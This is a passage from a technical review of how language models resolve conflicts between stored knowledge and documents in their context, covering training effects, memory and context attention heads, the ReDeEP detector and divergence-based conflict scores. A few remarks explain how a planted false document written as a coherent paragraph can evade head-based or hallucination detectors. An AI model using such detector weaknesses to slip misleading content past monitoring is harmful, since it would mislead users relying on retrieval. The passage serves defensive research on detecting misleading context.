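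The amount of text a model sees at once during pretraining may also affect how much it stores. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model can predict the next token without memorizing the relevant information if that information is already in the context. They trained models of four sizes, from 20 to 750 million parameters, on the same quantity of text from long books, changing only the context length. At all four sizes, accuracy on closed-book multiple-choice questions peaked at a context length of about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

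They also prove that the minimum information a model must store to reach a given error rate can't rise as its context gets longer, since the model could ignore the extra text. This shows that a model could store less, but not that training will make it do so. More direct evidence is that, with longer contexts, training updates to the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often associate with stored facts, became smaller relative to updates to the attention heads.

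Uzunoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3 models one type of component at a time. Updating only the feed-forward blocks made the models more accurate without documents and less affected by misleading ones. Updating only the attention heads made them more dependent on the documents. The pretraining experiment didn't include any conflicts, and its models were tiny by current standards.

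### Instruction tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Kim and colleagues measured its effect on two models using Tulu, a popular collection of such examples. Pythia-6.9B followed the context in 5.3% of conflicts before tuning and 77.7% after, and OLMo-7B rose from 38.9% to 71.6%.

Before-and-after figures like these can miss a reversal during training. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning. Llama 2 7B's average context-following rate rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. They found the same rise and fall in Pythia and Mistral models and with three training datasets. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving while context-following fell, so a developer who watched only those scores would have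 missed the decline.

Goyal and colleagues tested some simple explanations for the decline in context-following. To check whether the models were memorizing facts that contradicted the test passages, they removed every training example that mentioned a country or its capital. Context-following on questions about capitals still declined. A shortage of examples with documents did not explain the decline either, because it also appeared when they trained only on such examples. It even appeared with SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the exact answer.

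Removing the 25% of examples whose responses the model could most easily predict without the context almost eliminated the decline. A proposed explanation is that many training documents merely repeat what the model already knows. For instance, a model given a passage about Einstein's love of playing the violin can answer from memory which instrument he played. It needs the passage if the question is about an unknown person called Emmy.

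Examples that require reading the passage influence training most at first, but examples the model can answer from memory can have more influence later. For a single-token answer, the training signal is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. Suppose p is 0.05 for the question about Emmy and 0.70 for the one about Einstein. The signals are then 0.95 and 0.30, so the model mainly learns to read the passage. Once p for Emmy reaches 0.90, her signal falls to 0.10. If Einstein's is still 0.30, his question now has more influence, and the model can improve on it by relying more on memory.

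Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input is a context word, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The logit for each possible answer is:

logit = a₁ × support from context + a₂ × support from subject + a₃ × support from relation

The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ show how much attention each word receives, and add up to 1. Under the proof's assumptions, the first training step shifts attention towards the context and the next shifts it back towards the subject. So if the context gives a false capital, that answer becomes more likely relative to the remembered one, then less likely. In Llama 2 7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

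None of the remedies they tried was fully satisfactory:

- **Removing examples the model can answer from memory** nearly stopped the decline, but lowered benchmark scores. It is also difficult when a dataset doesn't separate the context from the request.
- **Adding passages with substituted names** improved context-following on false biographies when the additions equalled 10% of the training set. It didn't help when the instruction was to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%.
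- **Updating only the weights that determine where attention goes** helped with passages about invented world events, but not with the biographies or quotations.

Even so, training with documents can leave a model more reliant on context than training without them. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions of each of three models on the same collection of requests, one with supporting documents and one without. On a test with altered passages, the versions trained with documents were more accurate:

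| Base model | Trained without documents | Trained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 |

This is consistent with the rise and fall that Goyal and colleagues found, because Lee and colleagues compared finished models. The versions trained with documents did worse when they had to answer from memory. Training a single model on an even mix of the two kinds of example gave the best balance for one model, but using two models and choosing between them based on whether a document was available worked better still.

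The format of a conversation also affects how well a model uses its context. Chat models receive text in a template, with markers showing which parts come from the user and which from the assistant. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked models to find a sentence hidden in unrelated text. Most did worse after instruction tuning, but much of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the template. With the same weights, Llama 2 13B missed 7.9% of the key words with the template and 4.2% without it. The models paid less attention to the user's text when the template was present.

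Artificially increasing that attention cut Llama 2 13B's misses to 6.3%, but slightly reduced its accuracy on questions that required arithmetic. As a better remedy, Wang and colleagues added a special token to training requests whose responses depended heavily on the user's text. Adding the same token when using the trained model improved its performance on tasks that needed the context. The hidden sentences didn't contradict the models' stored knowledge, so these experiments measure how well a model finds information, not which source it follows in a conflict.

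### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This could strengthen the model's habits, since familiar answers are often right, or teach it to change its answer when the evidence changes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small models trained on a puzzle game. The conflict was between a learned rule (a key opens a chest) and repeated failures, rather than between memory and a document.

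A working key opens the chest 80% of the time. If a fraction *v* of locks have changed so that the key never works, the probability that this lock has changed after *k* failures is:

probability = *v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*) × 0.2ᵏ)

With *v* at 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. In this game, trying the other tool is the better choice once the probability exceeds about 44%, so an ideal player switches after two failures.

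Before reinforcement learning, the models switched with almost exactly these probabilities (22% and 56%), because the games they had learned from were played that way. Reinforcement learning changed the figures to 10% and 77%, making the models more decisive in both directions, but their probabilities no longer matched the strength of the evidence.

Reinforcement learning made switching rarer where it was already rare in the original games. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and the model learns to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. A training run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch. A run usually learned to switch for all nine rules or for none, so two runs with the same settings could produce models that behaved in opposite ways.

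Training a model to reason can weaken its response to documents even as its accuracy improves. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and a larger one guides it token by token. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers, then edited each paper so that it supported a different answer. The table's last column shows the share of correctly answered questions on which the model kept its original answer after the edit.

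| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Kept original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Larger model's written reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

Distillation had the largest effect on questions where the model had favoured the original answer before training, even without seeing the paper. In the quarter of questions with the strongest preference, the share of kept answers rose by about 20 points, compared with 5 in the weakest quarter. With only one paper per question, a model can do equally well by reading the paper or recalling the answer. The remedy in the last row therefore pairs each question with two papers that support different answers, and it reversed much of the effect. Showing the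 larger model the exact passage that contained the answer worked better, raising accuracy on the original papers to 60.6% and cutting the share of kept answers to 14.8%.

The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what developers reward, and they can also reward resistance to misleading documents. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a model to answer correctly from memory, use helpful documents, and return to a correct memory when documents mislead.

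Many recent models can also write out their reasoning before answering, and turning on this "thinking" mode can change what a model appears to know. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.1% to 41.4% with thinking on, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 23.0% to 25.9%.

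Thinking doesn't seem to make models much better at judging sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with and without thinking. In both modes, the models trusted sources with impossible statistics about as much as those with valid ones. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) included reasoning models and versions of them with thinking turned off. In the study's reference condition, all eight models followed the context 95% to 99% of the time, which left little room for thinking to make a difference.

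### Moving a detector to a new model

None of these studies calibrated a conflict detector on one model and then applied it to a successor, but several found large changes in the signals that a detector might use.

Lee and colleagues compared a model's activations with and without a document, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B trained without documents and 0.55 for the version trained with them. A detector that flagged any similarity below 0.7 might flag few documents for the first version and most documents for the second, whether or not there was a conflict.

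Training can also shift output probabilities. In a puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, reinforcement learning changed how strongly the models responded to the same failures. A threshold chosen before that training would therefore represent a different strength of evidence afterward.

Probes are even harder to transfer. Bae and colleagues trained a probe on each layer's residual stream to distinguish conflicting from non-conflicting prompts. On factual questions, accuracy reached 99.4% in the 8B model, compared with about 67% for always guessing the more common class. When they applied the same probes to code, accuracy in most layers was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. It reached 80.7% in one layer of the 8B model but was back to 50% two layers later, and in one layer of the 3B model it was 28.4%.

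These failures occurred within a single model when only the task changed. A successor model may also have vectors of a different length, in which case the old probe won't run on it.

Bae and colleagues also tried steering the models towards one source by adding a vector to the residual stream. On questions about capitals, this changed the source of the answer in 23.1% of attempts with the 3B model but only 2.0% with the 8B model. On questions about Olympic winners, it worked more often with the 8B model (11.7%) than with the 3B model (1.9%). An intervention that works on one model may therefore do little on a larger one from the same family.

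The operator would need to repeat the closed-book test on the successor model, with the deployed system's chat template and thinking mode, and then recalibrate the detector. Old test cases may no longer contain a conflict. For example, if the successor has learned that Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services, a news item naming him no longer conflicts with its memory, but an old page naming Andy Jassy does.

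## What happens inside the model when the two sources disagree?

When the context gives Tokyo as the capital of France, the model has two possible answers, Tokyo from the context and Paris from memory. In the models researchers have studied most closely, attention heads bring information about both answers to the last token of the prompt, mainly in the later layers. The model then outputs whichever answer has more total support. No single component seems to compare the two answers and choose between them. It is less clear whether a given head always supports the same source.

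### How researchers test what a component does

The logit lens is a common way to look inside a model. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, which gives a logit for Paris and one for Tokyo at every layer. Applying the same calculation to one attention head's output shows which answer the head promotes. But a head that promotes Tokyo may have no effect on the final answer if later components cancel out its contribution. The logit lens can also be unreliable, especially in early layers.

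To establish cause, researchers change a component's output and see whether the model's answer changes. Ablation, or knocking out, sets the output to zero. Rescaling multiplies it by some number. Patching replaces it with the same component's output on a different prompt.

*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* applies patching to ATLAS, a RAG model. If a passage says that Stockholm became the capital of Sweden in 1634, ATLAS answers Stockholm, and if the passage says Milan, it answers Milan. To test a component, the researchers run the model on the Milan passage and save the component's activations. They then run it on the Stockholm passage with the saved activations inserted, and measure how much this changes:

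log(probability of Milan / probability of Stockholm)

A large increase means that the component helps carry the copied answer to the output.

The same paper finds that copying also depends on whether the passage appears relevant. Naming the right country mattered more than making the false claim. ATLAS still answered Stockholm when given "Milan has been the capital since 1634", but it answered Milan with a probability of 0.98 when given "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", which does not mention a capital.

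### From the prompt to the answer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced a conflict through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Their example gave Rome as the capital of France, but the steps would be the same for Tokyo:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information to the vectors for "France" and "Tokyo". Ablating these blocks had a large effect on the answer's probability, while ablating late ones had little or none.
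2. Attention heads carry the question to the last token, first the relation ("capital") and then the country.
3. From about layer 24, attention heads bring the possible answers to the last token. Tokyo comes from the word "Tokyo", and Paris comes largely from the word "France" in the false sentence.

The evidence for the last step comes from blocking attention between particular words. When the model was going to answer from memory, blocking the last token's attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country in the same sentence made that answer less likely. The mention of France in the false sentence therefore helps the model recall Paris.

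Jin and colleagues also tried prompts with two sentences, one giving the true capital and the other a false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but now it mostly copied the name from the context instead of recalling it. An answer that matches the model's memory can therefore come from the context, which makes it harder to tell which source the model used.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to see at which layer each answer emerges. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the logits for both Apple and Google rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. Google's logit began to exceed Apple's after the fifth layer, and the model gave the answer from the context in 96% of cases.

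The logit for Apple might rise partly because the sentence calls for a company name, so the rise doesn't prove that the model recalled Apple and then overruled it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) also describes a problem with the prompts. More than half were about vehicles or computers, and most of these products had names that began with the correct answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". The model could find that answer in the prompt without recalling anything.

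Dotsinski and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts when the false statement was absent, so many of the supposed conflicts may not have been conflicts. The main results held after they removed these cases, but they found weaker evidence that the model stores the answer at the subject's position.

### Heads that promote or suppress an answer

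Yu and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that decide which source the model follows. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they calculated how much its output favoured the remembered capital over the one in the context. A head in layer 15 consistently favoured the remembered capital. When they multiplied its value vectors (the information it passes on) by a negative number, the share of answers from the context rose from 26% to 86%, and the share from memory fell from 43% to 4%.

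Pushing the model towards its memory was harder. Amplifying the same head raised the share of remembered answers to only 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, since feed-forward blocks also help store facts.

The head may also be better described as handling geography than memory in general. When the researchers translated its weights into tokens, many of the words it promoted were geographical. On a broader set of facts, the same negative multiplier reduced answers from both sources and increased invalid ones.

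Ortu and colleagues found that memory can also win less directly, when attention heads suppress the false answer. In GPT-2 small, two heads in the last two layers supplied about 70% of the attention heads' total support for the true answer, Apple. Both attended mainly to the false answer, Google, and lowered its logit, but did little to promote Apple. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of cases in which the true answer won from 4% to 50%.

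Suppressing the copied answer doesn't guarantee that the model will recall the right one, however. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). This alone raised GPT-2 small's share of true answers from about 5% to 50%. They then applied Ortu and colleagues' intervention to the same 4,329 questions:

| Answer | Before intervention | After intervention |
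|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| Context's false answer | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

The intervention nearly eliminated the false answer, but most of the answers it displaced became something other than the true one.

Adjusting attention heads was also much less effective in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Disabling it, or amplifying the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers from 15% to at most 22%. Either the larger model uses more heads to choose between the answers, or the logit lens misses the important ones.

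### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues proposed a general division between memory heads, which retrieve answers from the model's stored knowledge, and context heads, which retrieve them from the text. They identified these heads with a method called path patching. They recorded every head's activations on the normal prompt, then again with the false capital replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. They then reran the normal prompt with one head's activations taken from the placeholder prompt and every other head fixed at its original activations, so any change in the output had to come from that one head.

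The PH3 method then ablates the heads that promote one source so that the model relies more on the other. In tests on capital cities, across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, ablating context heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Ablating memory heads raised the average share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. The heads identified using capitals also affected answers about official languages, countries and continents, although the effect was sometimes much smaller.

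*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* challenges the idea that each head supports only one source. It compares contexts that state a false claim in a single sentence with contexts that support the same claim in a coherent paragraph. The researchers first used the single-sentence contexts to find the four strongest memory heads in Gemma-2B. Ablating any of these heads made the context's answer more likely. They then repeated the test with paragraphs. The table shows the change in the probability of the context's answer.

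| Ablated head | Single sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With a paragraph, the last two behaved as context heads. The paper calls this superposition, meaning that one head contributes to both memory and context. The table shows only that a head's role can change from one prompt to another, not that it carries both signals at once.

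A second experiment shows that the heads depend on one another. When the context was a coherent false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Ablating the single most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and ablating the best three raised it to 0.24. But ablating the best ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each of the ten helped when ablated alone. This is probably because removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which then behave differently.

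The paper also proves that this can happen in a simple two-layer transformer. The second-layer head copies from the context as long as the first-layer head marks what to copy. If the first-layer head is missing, the second-layer head recalls the stored fact instead. Both heads look like context heads when tested, so a method that removes both also removes the model's ability to recall the fact.

The paper's method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), tries to avoid this problem. It first uses four example prompts to select a few heads, typically about five, whose rescaling favours the desired source in every type of conflict tested. It then runs the model twice on each question. The first run leaves the model unchanged and saves those heads' outputs. The second run adds the saved outputs, multiplied by a positive or negative number. The adjustments therefore use outputs that the heads produced before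 their inputs were changed.

In the three models whose averages are published in the main results, false paragraphs reduced accuracy to below 1%. JuICE raised it to between 73% and 85%, a single-run version of JuICE to between 53% and 74%, and PH3 to between 39% and 55%. The heads PH3 selected for capitals also worked for official languages but not for company headquarters, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a "memory" head can be specific to a subject.

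JuICE doesn't detect conflicts or decide which source is right. Someone has to choose the source to favour before using it.

### ReDeEP's two scores

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) turned a similar account into a detector. They studied cases where a retrieved document is accurate and relevant but the model's answer contradicts it or adds unsupported claims. They attribute these errors to the model using the document too little and adding too much from memory, so they measure each separately.

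The External Context Score measures how much the model uses the document. It is based on copying heads, attention heads whose weights tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to. For each answer token, ReDeEP takes the 10% of document tokens that a copying head attends to most and averages their final-layer vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's vector. A high score means the answer is close in meaning to the part of the document the head attended to.

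The Parametric Knowledge Score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the prediction. ReDeEP applies the logit lens just before and just after the block, which gives two probability distributions over the next token. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero when they are identical. ReDeEP uses only the later feed-forward blocks whose scores correlated with unsupported answers.

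It averages both scores over the answer and combines them:

hallucination score = α × (sum of Parametric Knowledge Scores) − β × (sum of External Context Scores)

The positive weights α and β come from a regression. In an invented example with one block, one head and both weights equal to 1, an answer copied from the document might have a parametric score of 0.1 and a context score of 0.8, for a total of 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. An answer from memory might have scores of 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so it would look more suspicious.

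In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on supported answers than on unsupported ones. To test whether the copying heads and the selected feed-forward blocks influence the answer, the researchers added noise to the heads' attention and amplified the blocks. Both changes reduced the likelihood of supported answers more than the same changes to other heads and blocks did. The copying heads usually attended to the right passage, but the model lost the information later.

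The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people have checked against documents. ReDeEP has one version that scores individual tokens and another that scores longer chunks of text. The table shows whichever did better.

| Model | ReDeEP | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 |

These improvements are modest, and the scores only indirectly measure where an answer came from. A feed-forward block can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to a stored fact, such as grammar. ReDeEP's emphasis on late feed-forward blocks also seems at odds with Jin and colleagues' result that ablating them barely affected GPT-2 XL's answer. The difference might come from the models or from the tasks, since Jin and colleagues studied one-word answers and Sun and colleagues studied full responses.

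ReDeEP also assumes that the document is right. A model that faithfully copied a planted document would tend to get a low hallucination score.

### When the subject appears in a picture

Models that accept images can resolve the same conflict differently depending on whether the prompt names the subject or shows a picture of it. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave seven such models false statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks. For example, the context might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and the question would then either name the tower or include a photograph of it. The researchers kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact when the false statement was absent.

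The table shows how often four of the models gave the remembered answer despite the false statement.

| Model and question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, country of a building | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, country of a building | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, artist of a work | 3.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, artist of a work | 14.5% | 24.5% |

These questions mostly showed large gaps, but others, such as those about celebrities' birth years, usually showed little or no gap. Gemma-3-27B showed no large gap on any question. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the gap persisted in the much larger Qwen model.

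Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. When the prompt names the Eiffel Tower, attention in the early layers connects the name to the false statement, and this suppresses the feed-forward blocks that would normally recall Paris. When the prompt shows a picture instead, the model needs more layers to match it to the name, and by then the feed-forward blocks have already recalled the stored fact.

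The researchers tested this in the smaller models by preventing the tokens for the subject from attending to the false statement. The model's preference shifted strongly towards memory for named subjects. This shift largely disappeared when they restored the feed-forward blocks' original outputs, which indicates that attention to the false statement had suppressed those blocks. Blocking attention had little effect for pictured subjects.

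They also took the picture's vectors from a late layer and inserted them into the first layer, so that the model could identify the subject earlier. The share of remembered answers fell, eventually almost to the level for named subjects.

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably narrow the gap between names and pictures. In Ministral-3-8B, it cut remembered answers by about 29 percentage points for both, so the gap barely changed. Using the same picture in the false statement and the question worked better, but using a different photograph of the same subject was less effective. A context-following rate measured on text may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles a photograph.

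### What this means for detecting a conflict

If both answers are present inside the model before it produces one, a detector could find a conflict even when the output shows no sign of it. The experiments suggest looking in the middle and later layers, where the answers reach the last token. But the work on images suggests that reading a false statement may suppress recall. If so, the remembered answer may be only weakly represented in the cases where the model gives the false answer. Running the model separately without the document would avoid that suppression.

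Relying on a few "memory heads" to detect conflicts looks risky. In the Gemma-2B experiment, two of the four strongest heads reversed their roles when the false claim came in a coherent paragraph, which is probably how someone planting a document would write it. Probes usually read the whole residual stream, so they don't require any one head to keep the same role.

The experiments also used small models and simple facts:

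| Work | Models used to study the mechanism | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-2 XL; Pythia, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters | National capitals |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small (117 million); Pythia, 6.9 billion | Facts with one-token answers |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | National capitals |
| *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* | Mainly Gemma-2B | National capitals |
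| Sun and colleagues (ReDeEP) | Mainly Llama 2 7B | Full answers based on documents |
| Paraselli and colleagues | Three models, 7 to 12 billion | Occupations, locations and artists |

Some evidence suggests that tidy, invented test material makes the mechanisms look simpler than they are. Pham and colleagues studied contradictions within a model's own memory, comparing invented biographies with real-world facts. They found attention heads specialized for one of the competing facts far more often with the invented biographies. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the most effective attention layer changed the answer in 62% of conflicts about invented people and 43% of those about real-world facts.

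## Can a conflict be measured from the model's output probabilities?

Output probabilities can show how much a document changed a model's answer. An operator runs the same question with and without the document and compares the probabilities of the possible answers. The run without the document is a closed-book test that records how likely every answer was, not just the top one. However, a large change doesn't prove that the document contradicted the model's memory, because the model may have had no answer stored.

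### Measuring the change

Let P be the probabilities without the document and Q the probabilities with it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P adds up, over every possible answer:

KL(Q‖P) = sum of Q(answer) × log₂(Q(answer) / P(answer))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) usually differ, so many researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares both with their average, M:

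JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The order makes no difference to the JSD, and in bits it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a document says that Tokyo is the capital of France, and the model's probabilities change as follows:

| Answer | Without document (P) | With document (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Tokyo | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 |
| Anything else | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.070 |

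KL(P‖M) is 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.475) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.455) + 0.09 × log₂(0.09/0.07), or about 0.81 bits. KL(Q‖M) is about 0.70 bits, so the JSD is about 0.75 bits. (Comparing P and Q directly gives 5.6 bits in one direction and 3.8 in the other.)

Now suppose a model has no stored answer to an obscure question and gives each of 100 candidates a probability of 0.01. A document raises the probability of one candidate to 0.90, and the other 99 share the remaining 0.10. The JSD is about 0.72 bits, almost the same as before, although the model had no stored answer for the document to contradict.

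Divergence can also be low when there is a real conflict. If the Tokyo document only lowers the probability of Paris from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises that of Tokyo from 0.01 to 0.10, the JSD is about 0.04 bits.

| Case | Conflict? | Highest probability without document | JSD in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model remembers Paris but switches to Tokyo | Yes | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Model has no stored answer and adopts the document's | No | 0.01 | 0.72 |
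| Model remembers Paris and keeps it | Yes | 0.90 | 0.04 |

A detector therefore also needs a measure of how confident the model was without the document, such as its highest probability. This distinguishes the model that switched to Tokyo from the one that had no stored answer. It doesn't help when the model keeps Paris, because a document that agrees with the model's memory would produce much the same figures. Missing this conflict may matter less to an operator, since the document didn't change the answer.

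### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Some documents change answers more than others, and some subjects are easier to change a model's answers about. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, give a score for each. The persuasion score of a context is the KL divergence between the model's answers given that context and its answers averaged over all contexts. The susceptibility score of an entity (the person, place or thing in the question) is the average persuasion score over those contexts. It also equals:

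susceptibility = entropy of the averaged answers − average entropy of the answers given each context

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose three equally likely contexts give London, Tokyo and Rome as the capital of France. If a model always copies the context, each city has a probability of one-third when averaged over the contexts. Every context then has a persuasion score of ln 3 (about 1.1 nats), and the susceptibility of France is also about 1.1 nats. If the model always answers Paris, all these scores are zero.

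Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 topics such as capitals and official languages. Each topic had 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts. In at least 95% of topics for open questions and 83% for yes-or-no questions, contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than contexts that didn't. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones in 73 of the 122 topics for open questions and 61 for yes-or-no questions.

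A high persuasion score did not reliably indicate that the model had adopted the context's answer. For open questions, contexts that changed the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answer to their own had significantly higher scores in 59% of topics than contexts that left the original answer in place. For yes-or-no questions, this was true in only 34% of topics. One possible reason is that a word such as "not" in the context makes the answer "No" more likely, whatever the sentence means.

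KL divergence also gives no indication of which answer gained probability. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, address this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves the model towards a chosen answer. In its general form, the score takes account of how similar the answers are, so that a film rating of 4 counts as closer to 5 than a rating of 2. In its simplest form, it is:

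score = probability of the chosen answer with the context − its probability without

In the example above, the score for Tokyo is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. The model with no stored answer also has a score of 0.89 for the answer it adopted, so this score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Scoring the remembered answer does, because the probability of Paris falls from 0.90 to 0.05, a score of −0.85, while no answer in the other model can fall by more than the 0.01 it started with. A large fall in the probability of a confident closed-book answer is therefore better evidence of contradiction than a high divergence.

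Probabilities can also show an influence that does not appear in the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and asked for a rating from 0 to 9. The targeted score showed that the negative review had more effect at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle, but the models' ratings did not show this pattern.

### Comparing whole answers

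Du and colleagues used only the next token's probabilities, for speed. This works poorly when two answers begin with the same token, as New York and New Delhi usually do. It can also count a change of wording as a change of answer. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead had the model write ten complete answers with the document and ten without, then grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as the same answer.

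The *coherent persuasion score* is the average KL divergence between the groups of answers produced with the document and those produced without it. It first averages the model's token probabilities over all the answers in each group. It then gives every pair of groups equal weight, so an answer that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared nine times, which makes the score sensitive to occasional odd answers.

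They also calculated *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the model's answers to the same prompt vary in meaning. With V groups, their formula is:

semantic entropy = −(1/V) × sum of log(probability of each group)

They proposed this as a sign of conflict within the model's own memory.

The finding that changeable facts are hard to correct, reported earlier from Augenstein's summary, is based on these measures. Marjanović and colleagues counted a fact as static if nobody had edited its Wikidata entry, and as changeable if the entry had several edits. They took disputed facts from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects in which editors had reversed each other's changes. The table shows how often each model adopted an answer from the document that it hadn't given before.

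| Model | Static facts | Changeable facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

The coherent persuasion score was also highest for static facts in all three models. For changeable facts in Llama 2, the score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits but only 0.003 with semantic entropy, so the model's uncertainty without a document did not predict how much a document would change its answers. A regression that combined edits, popularity and semantic entropy explained only about 14% of the variation in the score.

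Without a document, the models gave the expected answer to only 9–13% of the questions about static facts and 7–10% of those about changeable facts. Many documents must therefore have supplied a missing answer or replaced a wrong guess, so the results in the table are weaker evidence about conflict than they appear.

### Using the difference to choose an answer

Researchers have mostly used these comparisons to change a model's answers, not to raise an alarm. The original method is context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. It runs the model with and without the document and combines the logits before choosing each token:

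new logit = (1 + α) × logit with document − α × logit without document

A larger α gives more weight to whatever the document made more likely. One of their examples is a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. With some invented probabilities, CAD would work like this:

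| Answer | Without document | With document | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Anything else | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

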